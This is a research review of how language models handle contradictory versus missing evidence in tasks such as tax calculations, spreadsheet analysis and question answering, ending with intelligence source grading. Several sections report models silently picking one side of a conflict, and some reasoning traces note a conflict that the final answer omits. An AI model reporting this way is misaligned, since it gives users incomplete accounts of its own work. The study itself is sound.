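- **1 point** if the model refused to answer or asked for clarification, and gave the right reason.
- **0.5 points** if it recognised the problem but still gave a speculative or substitute answer.
- **0 points** if it answered without a valid refusal, gave the wrong reason for refusing, or produced nothing usable.

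The eight models averaged 16.49% on deletions and 0.46% on conflicts, and none scored above 1.54% on conflicts. They gave 2,848 responses to the conflict tasks, so their combined score equals about 13 full refusals. Even if every point came from half marks, only about 26 responses, or less than 1%, earned any credit.

This is stronger evidence of silent resolution than the tax study provides, because models in the tax study had no way to attach a warning to their answers. Here the models could write whatever they liked, but they almost never included a warning, even though one next to an answer would normally have earned half marks.

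The deletion scores are low as well. GPT-5.5 had the best average over all seven kinds of damage, at 24%. Its score on deletions alone works out at about 34%. One likely reason these scores are lower than those in the tax test is that the tax prompt included an instruction to return null when the facts did not settle the answer, which reminded models that this could happen. Shi and colleagues report that warning models about damaged data in the prompt raised scores significantly, especially for stronger models, but that scores remained low.

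The published transcripts show several ways of failing. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to find the average score of a company's outsourced staff and the share who performed well. The file had two columns headed "Total Score", and GPT-5.5 found that they differed in 399 rows. But the software that read the file had automatically renamed one of them "Total Score.1", and GPT-5.5 assumed the column without the suffix was the real one. It reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers, whereas the other column would have given 69.79%.

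Claude Sonnet 5 had to add up how many kitchen range hoods a company had launched. Two records for the same model and barcode range gave quantities of 43 and 25, so the correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record was right. Claude Sonnet 5 added both quantities and reported 1,176, which is wrong in either case. A model that overlooks a contradiction can therefore combine the conflicting records into an answer that neither supports, instead of choosing one.

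A model could also notice a gap and still respond badly. Another task was to count the people who appeared in both of two files, one of which the researchers had removed. Qwen3.6 27B noticed that the file was missing but still answered "0".

### How fair are the comparisons?

In the tax study, the accurate models almost never gave the intact case's answer when the case was incomplete, but usually gave it when the case was contradictory. This is the study's largest contrast, but a model that ignored both defects completely would produce it too. Such a model could reach the intact answer of $6,621 only by luck if Alice's income were missing, but could still calculate it if the case gave two filing statuses, because every number it needs would still be there.

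Abstention, the researchers' main measure, is the fairer comparison because a model could return null just as easily in either condition. On average, the six models abstained 66% of the time on gaps and 12% of the time on contradictions.

Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge a problem with that comparison. They removed only numbers and contradicted only categories, such as "married" or "files jointly", so the results may partly reflect a difference between numbers and categories. They did not remove categories because a reader can often infer a missing one from the rest of the case. A missing number prevents the calculation, whereas a model can fill in a missing category with a plausible default.

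The intact cases suggest that models calculate answers despite some gaps. The checkers complained that many of these cases omitted the filing status, deductions or other details, yet GPT-5 mini calculated an answer for all 91 of them. If the researchers had created gaps by removing filing statuses and contradictions by giving conflicting incomes, the difference in abstention might have been much smaller.

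Loose contradictions explain less. Only 21 of the 108 contradictory cases concern dependents. Even if it was right to answer all 21 and every abstention fell among the other 87, the most cautious of the four accurate models would have abstained on only 18% of those 87.

The answer format allowed only a number or null, which also suits gaps better than contradictions. Null is a complete response to a missing income, but the best response to Alice's contradictory case might be "$6,621 if they filed separately" or a number with a warning. Giving the number was somewhat reasonable if the model assigned a higher probability to separate filing.

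But the format cannot be the whole explanation. The models in TrustDABench could write freely, yet their answers contained almost nothing about conflicts. The models in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* missed most conflicts even when they weren't required to answer with only a name.

A different weakness of TrustDABench is that some kinds of damage are easier to see than others. If a program tries to read a column that no longer exists, it stops with an error message. An extra record in a table of more than a thousand rows causes no error, so a model will find it only if it looks for duplicates or happens to read the right rows.

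The scores partly fit this explanation. Among deletions, models did best when a whole column was absent, less well when values were blank, and worse still when the missing evidence mattered only at a later step. But blank values often cause no error either, since common software leaves them out of an average. Yet models scored higher on blank values than on either kind of conflict in both sets of tasks. Visibility therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the difference between 16.49% and 0.46%.

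A cleaner experiment would remove a fact from one copy of a case, contradict the same fact in another copy, and let the model add a warning to its answer. Neither study did this, and neither covers models released since September 2026, which may behave differently.

### Weaker and contrary evidence

A third study from August 2026 seems to show no difference between gaps and conflicts. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, used 60 files derived from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each file had four versions: intact, compressed with loss of detail, with parts missing, and with conflicting or distracting information. A single model, GLM-5.2, made a decision on each version, audited that decision, and then handled the case as an escalation. Its success rate on intact files was 42% to 52%, depending on the stage, and zero on all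 three damaged versions at every stage.

This result may follow from the definition of success. An output succeeded only if it had the right format and the model judged the evidence valid, so a model that correctly recognised a conflict would fail. On the intact files, all 85 correctly formatted outputs succeeded, so every failure there was a formatting failure. On the damaged files, none of the 385 correctly formatted outputs succeeded. GLM-5.2 may have recognised every damaged file, which would be a very good result.

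The audit results support this reading. GLM-5.2 reported a problem in all 141 correctly formatted audits of damaged files, including all 52 audits of conflicting ones. On TrustDABench, the same model scored close to zero on conflicts. The two tests used different materials, but the contrast matches the tax study, in which models missed contradictions while calculating but found them while checking.

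Rahman's study cannot show whether conflicts are slightly harder to detect than gaps, because the model detected both every time. Rahman also did not release the prompts or the raw responses, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the conflicts were.

Programming offers a looser comparison. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite the instructions for standard coding exercises so that they were incomplete, contradictory or ambiguous. Models were poor at telling clear instructions from defective ones, scoring between −0.1 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the instructions were defective, the share of exercises that models solved on the first attempt fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

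That range covers all three defects, so it does not show whether models fail more often on contradictions than on gaps, but the types of error differed. Incomplete instructions mostly led to code with the wrong inputs or outputs. When the researchers dropped the word "triangular" from a request to calculate the volume of a triangular prism, the model assumed that the user would supply the area of the base. Contradictory instructions mostly led to code that ran but followed faulty logic. However, these instructions contained conflicting requirements, not conflicting evidence, and a programmer can sometimes satisfy two conflicting requirements. For example, one contradictory request asked for code and a written formula, and the model supplied both.

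Some evidence suggests that models do slightly better on contradictions than on gaps. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) tests a method in which a model considers a question from several angles before deciding whether to answer. The test used factual claims that human annotators had labelled as having conflicting or insufficient evidence. When the model rightly abstained, it mistook 14.3% of the conflicts for insufficient evidence and 18.7% of the cases of insufficient evidence for conflicts, so it was a little better at identifying conflicts. But these figures leave out every conflict on which the model failed to abstain, and those cases matter most for silent resolution.

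Models can also notice missing information and then ignore it, as they can with contradictions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), which deals only with missing information, scores whether a model detects the missing condition separately from whether it abstains, because a model can do one without the other.

In medicine, recent tests cover gaps but not contradictions. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) includes 1,500 questions about facts that never came up in a patient's conversations with doctors. Four models abstained on 70% to 91% of these questions when given all the conversations, and on 88% to 99% when given only the latest visit. More text made the models more likely to invent an answer.

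*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a test on medical exam questions. When the researchers removed either the correct option or the clinical information, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the option that acknowledged the problem on about 80 of 100 questions. The researchers had stated in the prompt that such an option existed.

These abstention rates are similar to the better rates for gaps in the tax study. The medical results don't show whether models handle gaps better than contradictions, because neither test gave the models contradictory records. Mathematics has suitable material for a direct comparison. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), the ReliableMath benchmark contains 1,102 problems that its creators made unsolvable by removing essential information or adding a contradiction.

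### Does bad evidence cost more accuracy than no evidence?

Conflicts may also make answers less accurate, but testing this requires comparing a model's answers with and without bad evidence.

*ClashEval* (2024) made this comparison for conflicts between a document and a model's learned knowledge. Wu and colleagues asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Each model answered once without a document and once with a document containing the answer. The researchers sometimes changed that answer, for example by making a dose ten times larger or slightly altering a name.

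The paper's abstract reports that models accepted wrong information from documents over their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time". That figure holds for only two of the six models, GPT-4o (61%) and GPT-3.5 (63%). The other four did so between 31% (Claude Opus) and 53% (Llama 3) of the time. Models were less likely to adopt a wrong answer the further it was from the truth, and less likely to abandon an answer they had given with high confidence.

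The models would have done better on those questions with no document than with a wrong one. Every model had answered them correctly from memory, but with the wrong document, accuracy fell to between 21% (Llama 3) and 59% (Claude Opus).

But the models would not have done better overall by ignoring the documents. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, models adopted the document's answer 79% to 90% of the time. All six models are now old, and the experiment tested whether they answered correctly, not whether they mentioned the disagreement.

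*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures for conflicts within a model's input. Its benchmark, ConflictQA, combines ordinary text with facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". The researchers tested 12 models and warned them that the text and the graph might conflict.

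Either source alone was enough to answer 802 of the questions. When both sources were correct, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer to 87% of these. This fell to 32% when the researchers replaced the facts in the database with false ones, and to 52% when they replaced those in the text instead.

These large falls compare conflicting evidence with agreeing evidence, not with missing evidence. They are also close to what random choice would produce. If GPT-5.1 had picked one source at random and otherwise answered as well as before, it would have been right about 44% of the time. It actually averaged 42% over the two conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini would have scored about 43% by that method, and it actually averaged 45%. If nothing in the input shows which source to trust, a loss of roughly this size is reasonable. However, the models could have known many of these facts from training and drawn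 on that knowledge.

Exact scoring also overstates how often models fail on conflicts, because it gives no credit for naming both answers. When GPT-4o was asked where Nixon died and given false text that named Los Angeles, it answered "Los Angeles, New York City". Exact scoring counts this answer as wrong, although it tells a reader more than either city alone.

GPT-4o seems to have often given both a right and a wrong answer when the database facts were false. A second measure, F1, gives partial credit for such answers. With consistent evidence, GPT-4o scored 88% on F1 and 85% on exact answers. With false database facts, it scored 54% on F1 and 33% on exact answers. If every partly correct answer listed one right name and one wrong one, GPT-4o named both for about a third of the questions. Listing both names doesn't explain that the sources disagree, but it does show the reader both answers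 instead of silently picking one.

Another 430 questions, which required models to combine text with database facts, come closer to comparing bad evidence with none. The researchers kept all the original evidence and added false evidence, so any loss of accuracy is due to the additions. False database facts reduced GPT-5.1's rate of exact answers from 58% to 34%. False text, added to a different selection of correct evidence, reduced it from 83% to 56%. All 12 models did worse, by 9 to 29 percentage points with false database facts and by 21 to 43 with false text.

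Neither ClashEval nor ConflictQA shows that contradictions lower accuracy more than gaps in essential evidence. ClashEval's models could answer from memory when they had no document, and ConflictQA has no condition in which a needed fact is absent. The tax cases do include missing facts, and there gaps lowered accuracy more than contradictions did. The accurate models still reached the intact case's figure in most of the contradictory cases, but in almost none of the cases with a missing number.

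## Why do models pick one side without saying so?

Several explanations could each be partly right, because they cover different parts of the behaviour:

- A missing fact stops a calculation but a contradiction does not, so the model carries on.
- Features such as order and repetition decide which side the model picks.
- The model picks the side that matches its learned knowledge.
- The model registers the conflict internally but leaves it out of the answer.

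Training may also contribute, if it rewards a definite answer more than a qualified one.

### Nothing stops the calculation

Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that removing a number from a tax case leaves a step with no input, so the model cannot proceed. Adding a second filing status still leaves every step with an input, so the model probably defaults to one value and finishes. They offer this only as a possibility. Their study recorded the models' final answers but not their reasoning.

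Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) ran a related test in pure logic in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*. They gave sixteen open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) a fact, X0, and a chain of rules: if X0 then X1, if X1 then X2, and so on to X5. They also told the models that X2 was false. The models had to say whether X5 was "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

A model can get from X0 to X5 without using the line about X2. The seven instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, usually answered "True" and gave the expected answer, "Indeterminate", once in 840 trials. Yet they got every consistent chain right, even at 128 steps.

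This fits the idea that models keep going when nothing stops them, but the test has weaknesses. "True" was the right answer for every consistent chain, so a model that always answered "True" would get full marks on those and none on the contradictions. The prompt did not include an instruction to use "Indeterminate" for contradictory rules, and by the principle of explosion "True" is also a valid conclusion. The test also had no version with a missing rule, so it cannot show that a gap would have stopped the same models.

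If the explanation is right, models should also continue past gaps that don't prevent them from finishing the task. They often do, as with the blank spreadsheet cells. But models handled the blank cells better than conflicting records, so something else must also contribute.

The explanation also doesn't account for why models fail to mention the conflict, since a model that finishes a calculation can still add a warning. In the spreadsheet test, GPT-5.5 noticed the conflicting "Total Score" columns and still based its answer on one of them.

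### Repetition, order and wording

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, studied which claim a model picks when the evidence gives no reason to prefer any of them. They inserted three incompatible statements about an invented place called Xaltruvia into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. In one set, each statement named a different capital (Fyrundell, Zequarith or Dralveth). The researchers then asked the model for the capital. Since the names were invented, no model could have learned an answer in training.

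They varied several features of the text:

- **Repetition:** each statement appeared once, twice or five times.
- **Order:** each name could come first, second or third.
- **Layout:** the statements were next to each other or spaced out, and were near the beginning, middle or end, or spread evenly through the text.
- **Subject:** the question was about geography, history or biology, and the surrounding article was either on a related subject or not.

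Across the ten models in the main test, 83% of answers named one candidate, 14% named more than one, and 3% declined or expressed uncertainty. Gemma-2-9B named one candidate 98% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 65% of the time. The prompt ended with "Answer:", which invites a short reply.

Two stronger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently detected the contradiction in a pilot with 50 texts and usually refused to pick a side, so the researchers did not test them further. The paper's summary that models "almost always fail to signal uncertainty" is therefore too broad. It leaves out the best models the researchers tried, and even in the main test, about one answer in six named several candidates or declined.

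To measure what decided the winner, Kurfalı and Östling calculated odds ratios from the probability each open-weight model gave to each name. An odds ratio of 2 means a feature doubles a statement's odds of winning. If three statements start with equal chances, an odds ratio of 63 raises one statement's chance from 33% to 97%, and 2.3 raises it to 54%.

| Model | Five mentions instead of one | Third instead of first, all together at the start | Third instead of first, spaced out near the end |
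|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 0.12 | about 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 0.12 | about 8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 6.2 | about 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.3 | 0.22 | about 1.3 |

(The last column multiplies the paper's odds ratio for coming third by its adjustment for that layout.)

Every model was more likely to choose a statement that was repeated. An ideal reasoner would give little weight to repeats within one document, because they are not independent reports. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the table, seems fairly resistant to repetition, but this depends on the measure. In the analysis of the models' written answers, five mentions of a statement multiplied this model's odds of choosing it by 138.

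The order of the statements mattered too. The paper's abstract reports a bias towards the latest statement, but its detailed results show no general rule. Llama-3.1-8B strongly favoured the first statement over the third when all three came at the start of the document, and strongly favoured the third when they were spaced out near the end.

Even the made-up names affected which answers models chose. In geography questions, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing Zequarith were about a twelfth of its odds of choosing Dralveth, and such preferences changed with the subject. The general patterns held when the researchers replaced the invented names with France, Sweden and Italy.

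The language of the evidence can also affect which answer a model picks. In *Conflict Blindness*, a talk on this research, Kurfalı (2026) describes texts that gave one name in one language and a different name in another. The researchers swapped the languages and checked whether the models' answers changed. Models tended not to pick the name given in Russian, even though they could find Russian statements when no other statement contradicted them. They also often preferred evidence in the language of the prompt.

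Other studies find order effects in different directions. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each document contributed to a model's answer. For documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the influence on Llama-3.1-8B, although there were about three documents on average. The first document had the most influence in all seven models tested.

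In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a 2026 thesis from the University of Waterloo, five models fact-checked rumours from the news and scientific claims about COVID-19, using either one document or two. The models often reversed their verdicts when the documents took the opposite stance, gave unstable verdicts when two documents disagreed, and were sensitive to document order. Reversing a verdict can be reasonable if the only available document now supports the opposite conclusion. But swapping the order of the same two documents should not change the verdict, unless the order reflects a ranking by quality.

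The thesis also suggests that models don't simply count documents. In a separate study of health questions with six models, documents written to mislead could reduce agreement with the correct answer to nearly zero. Adding one helpful document to a misleading set improved the results substantially, even though the misleading documents still outnumbered it.

These biases help explain which side the model picks, but not why it doesn't mention the other side. A model that recognised a perfectly balanced conflict but had to give one answer would still need some arbitrary way to choose, such as the order of the documents. So an answer that changes with that order doesn't prove that the model missed the conflict.

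### Learned knowledge as a tie-breaker

When documents disagree, a model can use what it learned in training as additional evidence. This is often sensible, because the model may have learned the fact from many sources.

In ConflictBank, Su and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and earlier on questions the models could answer from memory. When given one document that contradicted their memory, the models usually adopted the document's answer. When they also received a document that agreed with their memory, they kept the remembered answer in about 60% to 77% of the cases where they chose one of the two answers. Larger models kept it less often than smaller ones in the same family.

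But the order of the documents could matter more than what the model remembered. Llama 2 70B kept its remembered answer 93% of the time when the document that agreed with it was closest to the question, but only 39% of the time when the contradictory document was closest. The test was multiple choice, so it could not show whether the models would have mentioned the conflict.

Sun and colleagues asked whether the balance between memory and documents depends on the task. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

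- **Copying a sentence from a passage.** Conflict with learned knowledge made little difference.
- **Answering only from the passage.** Models did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned. They did worst when its claim was absurd, such as that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos.
- **Answering only from memory.** Contradictory passages still led models astray, and plausible ones did so more often.

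Models don't always favor the same source, and instructions only partly control which one they use. Repeating the passage or adding an explanation to it made models rely on it more, which helped when the passage was supposed to decide the answer and hurt otherwise.

In another task, the models received two passages that disagreed and had to give both answers. They scored higher when the passage that contradicted their learned knowledge was absurd than when it was plausible. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the more plausible passage. Another possibility is that an absurd contradiction is easier to notice.

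Newer models also mention obvious conflicts more often than subtle ones. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that supported false claims about health, economics and psychology. Each model had answered the underlying questions correctly at least 80% of the time without the documents. The researchers then asked the models to do practical work based on the documents, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The link between plausibility and flagging may be partly circular, because the models themselves rated the plausibility.

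Misleading context can also override what a model has learned. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 34%. Accuracy fell less on facts for which the model also answered related questions correctly.

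Knowledge from training probably matters when documents disagree about well-known facts. But it can't be the main reason models pick one side without saying so, because they also do this when their training didn't cover the question. For example, they had not learned the capital of Xaltruvia, or whether the fictional Alice and Bob in the tax cases filed jointly.

### Noticed but not reported

The remaining explanation is that models detect conflicts but leave them out of their answers. One reason to suspect this is that models often find a conflict when asked to look for one, as they did in the tax cases.

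The same thing happens with conflicting instructions. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) reports tests of models given two incompatible personas. The models raised the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the personas were compatible. During ordinary tasks, 50% of their answers mentioned no tension and only 7% stated that the personas were incompatible.

A model that finds the conflict when asked to look for it may not have detected it while doing the task, just as someone who finds a typo when asked to proofread a page may have missed it on first reading.

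Better evidence comes from reasoning traces, the text that some models write before their final answer. In a multiple-choice version of their test, Luo and colleagues asked for a short justification with each answer and checked whether the justification and the trace mentioned the conflict. Only about a third of the justifications did. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Users often see only the final answer, so they would not learn about these conflicts. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged conflicts more often in its justifications than in its reasoning.

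Luo and colleagues call the most common failure "silent adoption", meaning that the model follows the document without ever registering a conflict. But they identified these cases from the models' justifications, and some models had noted conflicts in their reasoning and then dropped them. In some cases of silent adoption, the model may therefore have noticed the conflict but not reported it.

### Looking for conflict inside the model

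A model could also register a conflict without writing anything about it. To test this, researchers examine *activations*, the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that works like this:

1. Collect many inputs that contain a conflict and matching inputs that do not.
2. Run the model on each input and record its activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h.
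3. Find weights w and a constant b for which 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for conflicting inputs and close to 0 for consistent ones. This is logistic regression.
4. Test the probe on inputs that it was not trained on.
5. Repeat this at other layers to see where the difference appears.

A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random conflicting input higher than a random consistent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

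Yang and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B that detected most types of conflict with an AUC above 0.85 in the model's middle to late layers. Conflicts over time and ambiguous names appeared earliest, while misinformation and conflicts that required several steps of inference appeared later. For differences of perspective, the signal peaked in the middle layers and then weakened. The main trends also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B.

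Other studies report similar signals for conflicts between a document and learned knowledge. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy at the 13th layer of Llama-3-8B. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that activations for agreeing and conflicting statements form two separable clusters.

However, a successful probe shows only that the activations differ between the two sets of inputs. If one set has more dates or a different writing style, a probe can learn to detect that instead of the conflict. Yang and colleagues think that temporal conflicts appear early because they rely on explicit markers, and the team had added dates to many of those examples.

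One safeguard is to test the probe on unfamiliar material. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) tested whether probes could detect conflicts in both factual questions and computer code. Signs of a signal shared by the two began to appear only as models got larger. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used a probe to find statements that a source text did not support. The probe scored 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1 on news articles, but 0.75 on a set of mainly logical contradictions. A high score on one kind of text may therefore not carry over to subtler conflicts.

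Even a real conflict signal may not influence the answer. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, distinguishes a conflict that exists in the input from one that is active at a particular point in the model's reasoning. Its probe checks each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it. Very few tokens in a long reasoning trace show an active conflict, so the researchers had to give those tokens extra weight when training the probe.

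Researchers have to change a signal to find out whether it influences the answer. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. *Where Knowledge Collides* uses this method to test which parts of a model influence its answers when its learned facts conflict. In *steering*, researchers add a chosen pattern to the activations as the model writes.

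Yang and colleagues used steering to reduce the influence of the first document. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on conflicts over time from 19.5% to 38.7%, but GPT-OSS-20B improved by only about one percentage point. The result suggests that a bias in the activations affects which side the model picks. However, the pattern they added was designed to even out the documents' influence and was different from the one their probes used to detect conflict, so the experiment does not show whether the conflict signal affects the answer.

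Researchers disagree more generally about how much a model's activations reveal beyond its output. The full title of one October 2026 paper, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, ends with "Mostly Not".

Probes show that some models process conflicting inputs differently from consistent ones, but this doesn't yet establish that models which pick one side without saying so have recognised the conflict.

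### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Reasoning seems to help models notice conflicts, but not reliably. In the logic test by Islam and colleagues, the nine reasoning models gave the expected answer on between 7.5% and 72.5% of the contradictory problems, while the instruction-tuned models gave it on almost none.

Comparisons of closely related models give very different estimates of how much reasoning helps. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero, while a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it scored 72.5%. But Gemma-4-12B also scored zero, and the version the researchers ran as a reasoning model scored only 7.5%. These figures are rough because each model had only 40 trials.

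The order of the evidence can affect whether a reasoning model detects a contradiction, as well as which side it picks. DeepSeek's Llama-based model was right 90% of the time when the contradiction came after the chain of rules and 55% of the time when it came before. Two of the larger reasoning models did better when the contradiction came first.

Reasoning also partly protected against misleading context in the study by Xu, Zhao and colleagues, which compared the ordinary and reasoning versions of the same Qwen3 model while other agents gave it wrong answers. When the model knew a fact but little about related facts, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points in the ordinary version and 23 in the reasoning version. When it knew more about the related facts, accuracy fell by 18 and 11 points, respectively.

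The tax cases suggest the opposite, because all four of the accurate models reasoned step by step and still calculated an answer in most cases that contained a contradiction. Sadowski and Chudziak note that this fits AbstentionBench's earlier finding that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They could not separate the effect of reasoning from that of ability, because every model that reasoned in their study was also accurate.

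Part of the difference may come from the purpose of the reasoning. A model that reasons towards an answer can mention a conflict, choose a side and move on. The traces Luo and colleagues examined show that a model can note a conflict in its reasoning without telling the reader about it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Kurfalı lists three possibilities for what happens inside a model. It may never represent the conflict, it may represent the conflict in early layers and lose it later, or it may represent the conflict throughout but let repetition, position, wording or language override it. He plans to use probes and activation patching to distinguish them.

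A fuller experiment would also vary the task. Suppose a model has to work out a ship's port fee, which depends on the day it docked, and can write a free-text answer. The researchers could change one feature of the file at a time:

- **Whether the defect stops the calculation.** Some files with no docking date would include a default day, so that the model could continue. Some files with two dates would come with a calculator that refuses to run until the model chooses one. If carrying on is the main cause of silence, models should overlook the gap with the default and report the contradiction that stops the calculator.
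- **Order and repetition.** If these change which day wins but not how often the model reports the conflict, they explain the choice but not the silence.
- **Learned knowledge.** The same test could use a famous ship whose docking date the model has learned. If models are silent just as often about an invented ship, memory is not the cause.

The researchers would then apply a conflict probe to the model's activations just before the answer in the cases where it silently picked a day. They would train the probe on unrelated subjects, with pairs of texts that differ only in whether two statements agree. That would make it harder for the probe to succeed by recognising a topic or a style.

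If the probe finds the conflict when the model reports it, but not at any layer when the model stays silent, the model probably never registered the conflict in the silent cases. If the signal appears in early layers and then fades, the model probably lost it in later layers. If the signal lasts until the answer, the researchers could strengthen it by steering. If the model then starts to mention both dates, without also reporting conflicts in consistent files, that would be good evidence that it had registered the contradiction and left it out.

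## How do intelligence analysts grade sources that disagree?

Intelligence services often attach a two-character grade, such as B2, to a report before passing it to analysts. The letter rates *source reliability*, which is how far analysts can trust the source, judged mainly by its record. The numeral rates *information credibility*, which is how likely the report is to be true, judged mainly by how well it fits with other reports. The system is called the Admiralty Code because the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War. NATO and the US Army also use it.

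Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, transcribes the definitions from a NATO standard of January 2003. In outline, they are:

| Letter | Source reliability | Numeral | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: may not be independent, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
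| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, and deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: lacks confirmation, but fits the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: unreliable more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: positively contradicts earlier information, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
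| F | Reliability cannot be judged: not used before | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The grader has to judge the source's reliability and the report's credibility independently, or the source's record could count twice. If a grader gave a report a 4 only because it came from a D source, an analyst who read "D4" might discount the report once for the letter and again for the number.

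### Contradiction and absence in the code

The code has separate grades for conflicting and missing evidence. Grades 4 and 5 mean that a report conflicts with something already known, 6 means that there is nothing to compare it with, and F means that the source has no record. An analyst can therefore tell whether a report has a conflict to look into (B5) or nothing to check it against (B6), which a single probability would not show.

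However, analysts can use the code only to grade reports that exist. If nobody reported which day a ship docked, they have nothing to grade. A grade of 6 shows that a report lacks context, which is a narrower problem than missing evidence.

Suppose a ship has docked on every day of the week in the past, so any day fits its known behaviour. The port, a B source, reports that the ship docked on Monday. Nothing confirms or contradicts this, so the grade is B3. The shipping agent, a C source, then reports Wednesday. This positively contradicts the port's report, so the grade is C5.

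If the agent's report had arrived first, it would have received C3 and the port's report B5. Under the definitions, graders compare each new report with what is already on file, but they are not instructed to revise the earlier grade. Unless they do so anyway, the order of arrival determines which report counts as "improbable".

This could reverse an analyst's conclusion. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report with each pair of grades was to be true. Their average answers were 0.67 for B3 and 0.25 for C5, which favours Monday, but 0.60 for C3 and 0.31 for B5, which favours Wednesday. The file would hold the same two reports from the same two sources in either order, so an ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion both times.

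A third report makes the grading harder. If a harbour pilot also says Monday, the pilot's report confirms the port's and contradicts the agent's, so it qualifies for both 1 and 5. The definitions don't specify which grade applies. Taken literally, the definition of 1 requires only that the reports come from different sources. The label, "confirmed by other sources", adds the requirement that they agree.

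The label "improbable" (5) can also mislead. If an excellent source contradicts an earlier report from a poor one, the new report gets A5, although it is probably right. The 5 shows the analyst that there is a contradiction, but not which earlier report is involved or where the two disagree.

Grade E has a similar problem, because it covers both sources that guess and sources that are usually wrong. When a report came from an "unreliable" (E) source and had no credibility grade, the captains gave it an 18% chance of being true. If only two answers are possible, the opposite answer is then 82% likely. On those numbers, an E source would be more useful than a B source, whose reports they gave a 73% chance of being true.

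### How consistently people use the grades

Graders often give matching letters and numerals. Samet describes a US Army field exercise, analysed by Baker, McKendry and Mace in 1968, in which fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the grades given, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone made up 74%.

Some matching is reasonable, since good sources usually send true reports. Samet points out that when nothing else is known, the source's record is the best guide to whether its report is true. But B2 is also a safe grade to give, because it makes a report look useful without committing the grader to certainty. Mismatched grades show that a trusted source has contradicted earlier reporting. A grader who gives such a report a B2 hides the contradiction from the analyst, much as a model does when it picks a side without mentioning the conflict. Samet's account of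 the exercise doesn't include how many reports really conflicted, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared grades from officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school on about one in seven reliability grades and almost half of the credibility grades. A flow chart of simple questions did not help. Credibility seems harder to grade consistently, even though Samet's captains split 18 to 19 on which was easier.

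In one of Samet's tasks, he told the captains that the enemy would certainly attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and the other named camp Y, and the captains had to choose between the reports using only their grades. In each of 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better numeral.

The captains followed the better credibility grade (the numeral) 72% of the time in the first session and 78% two weeks later. Only one captain usually followed the better reliability grade (the letter) in both sessions. When they gave probabilities instead, a drop of one credibility grade mattered about as much as a drop of two reliability grades.

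Favouring the numeral makes sense if it already reflects everything known about the report, including its source. But graders are supposed to leave the source out of the numeral, and 24 of the 37 captains said they could not truly judge the report and its source independently. When Samet gave them one grade and asked them to guess the other, 27 treated the two grades as linked.

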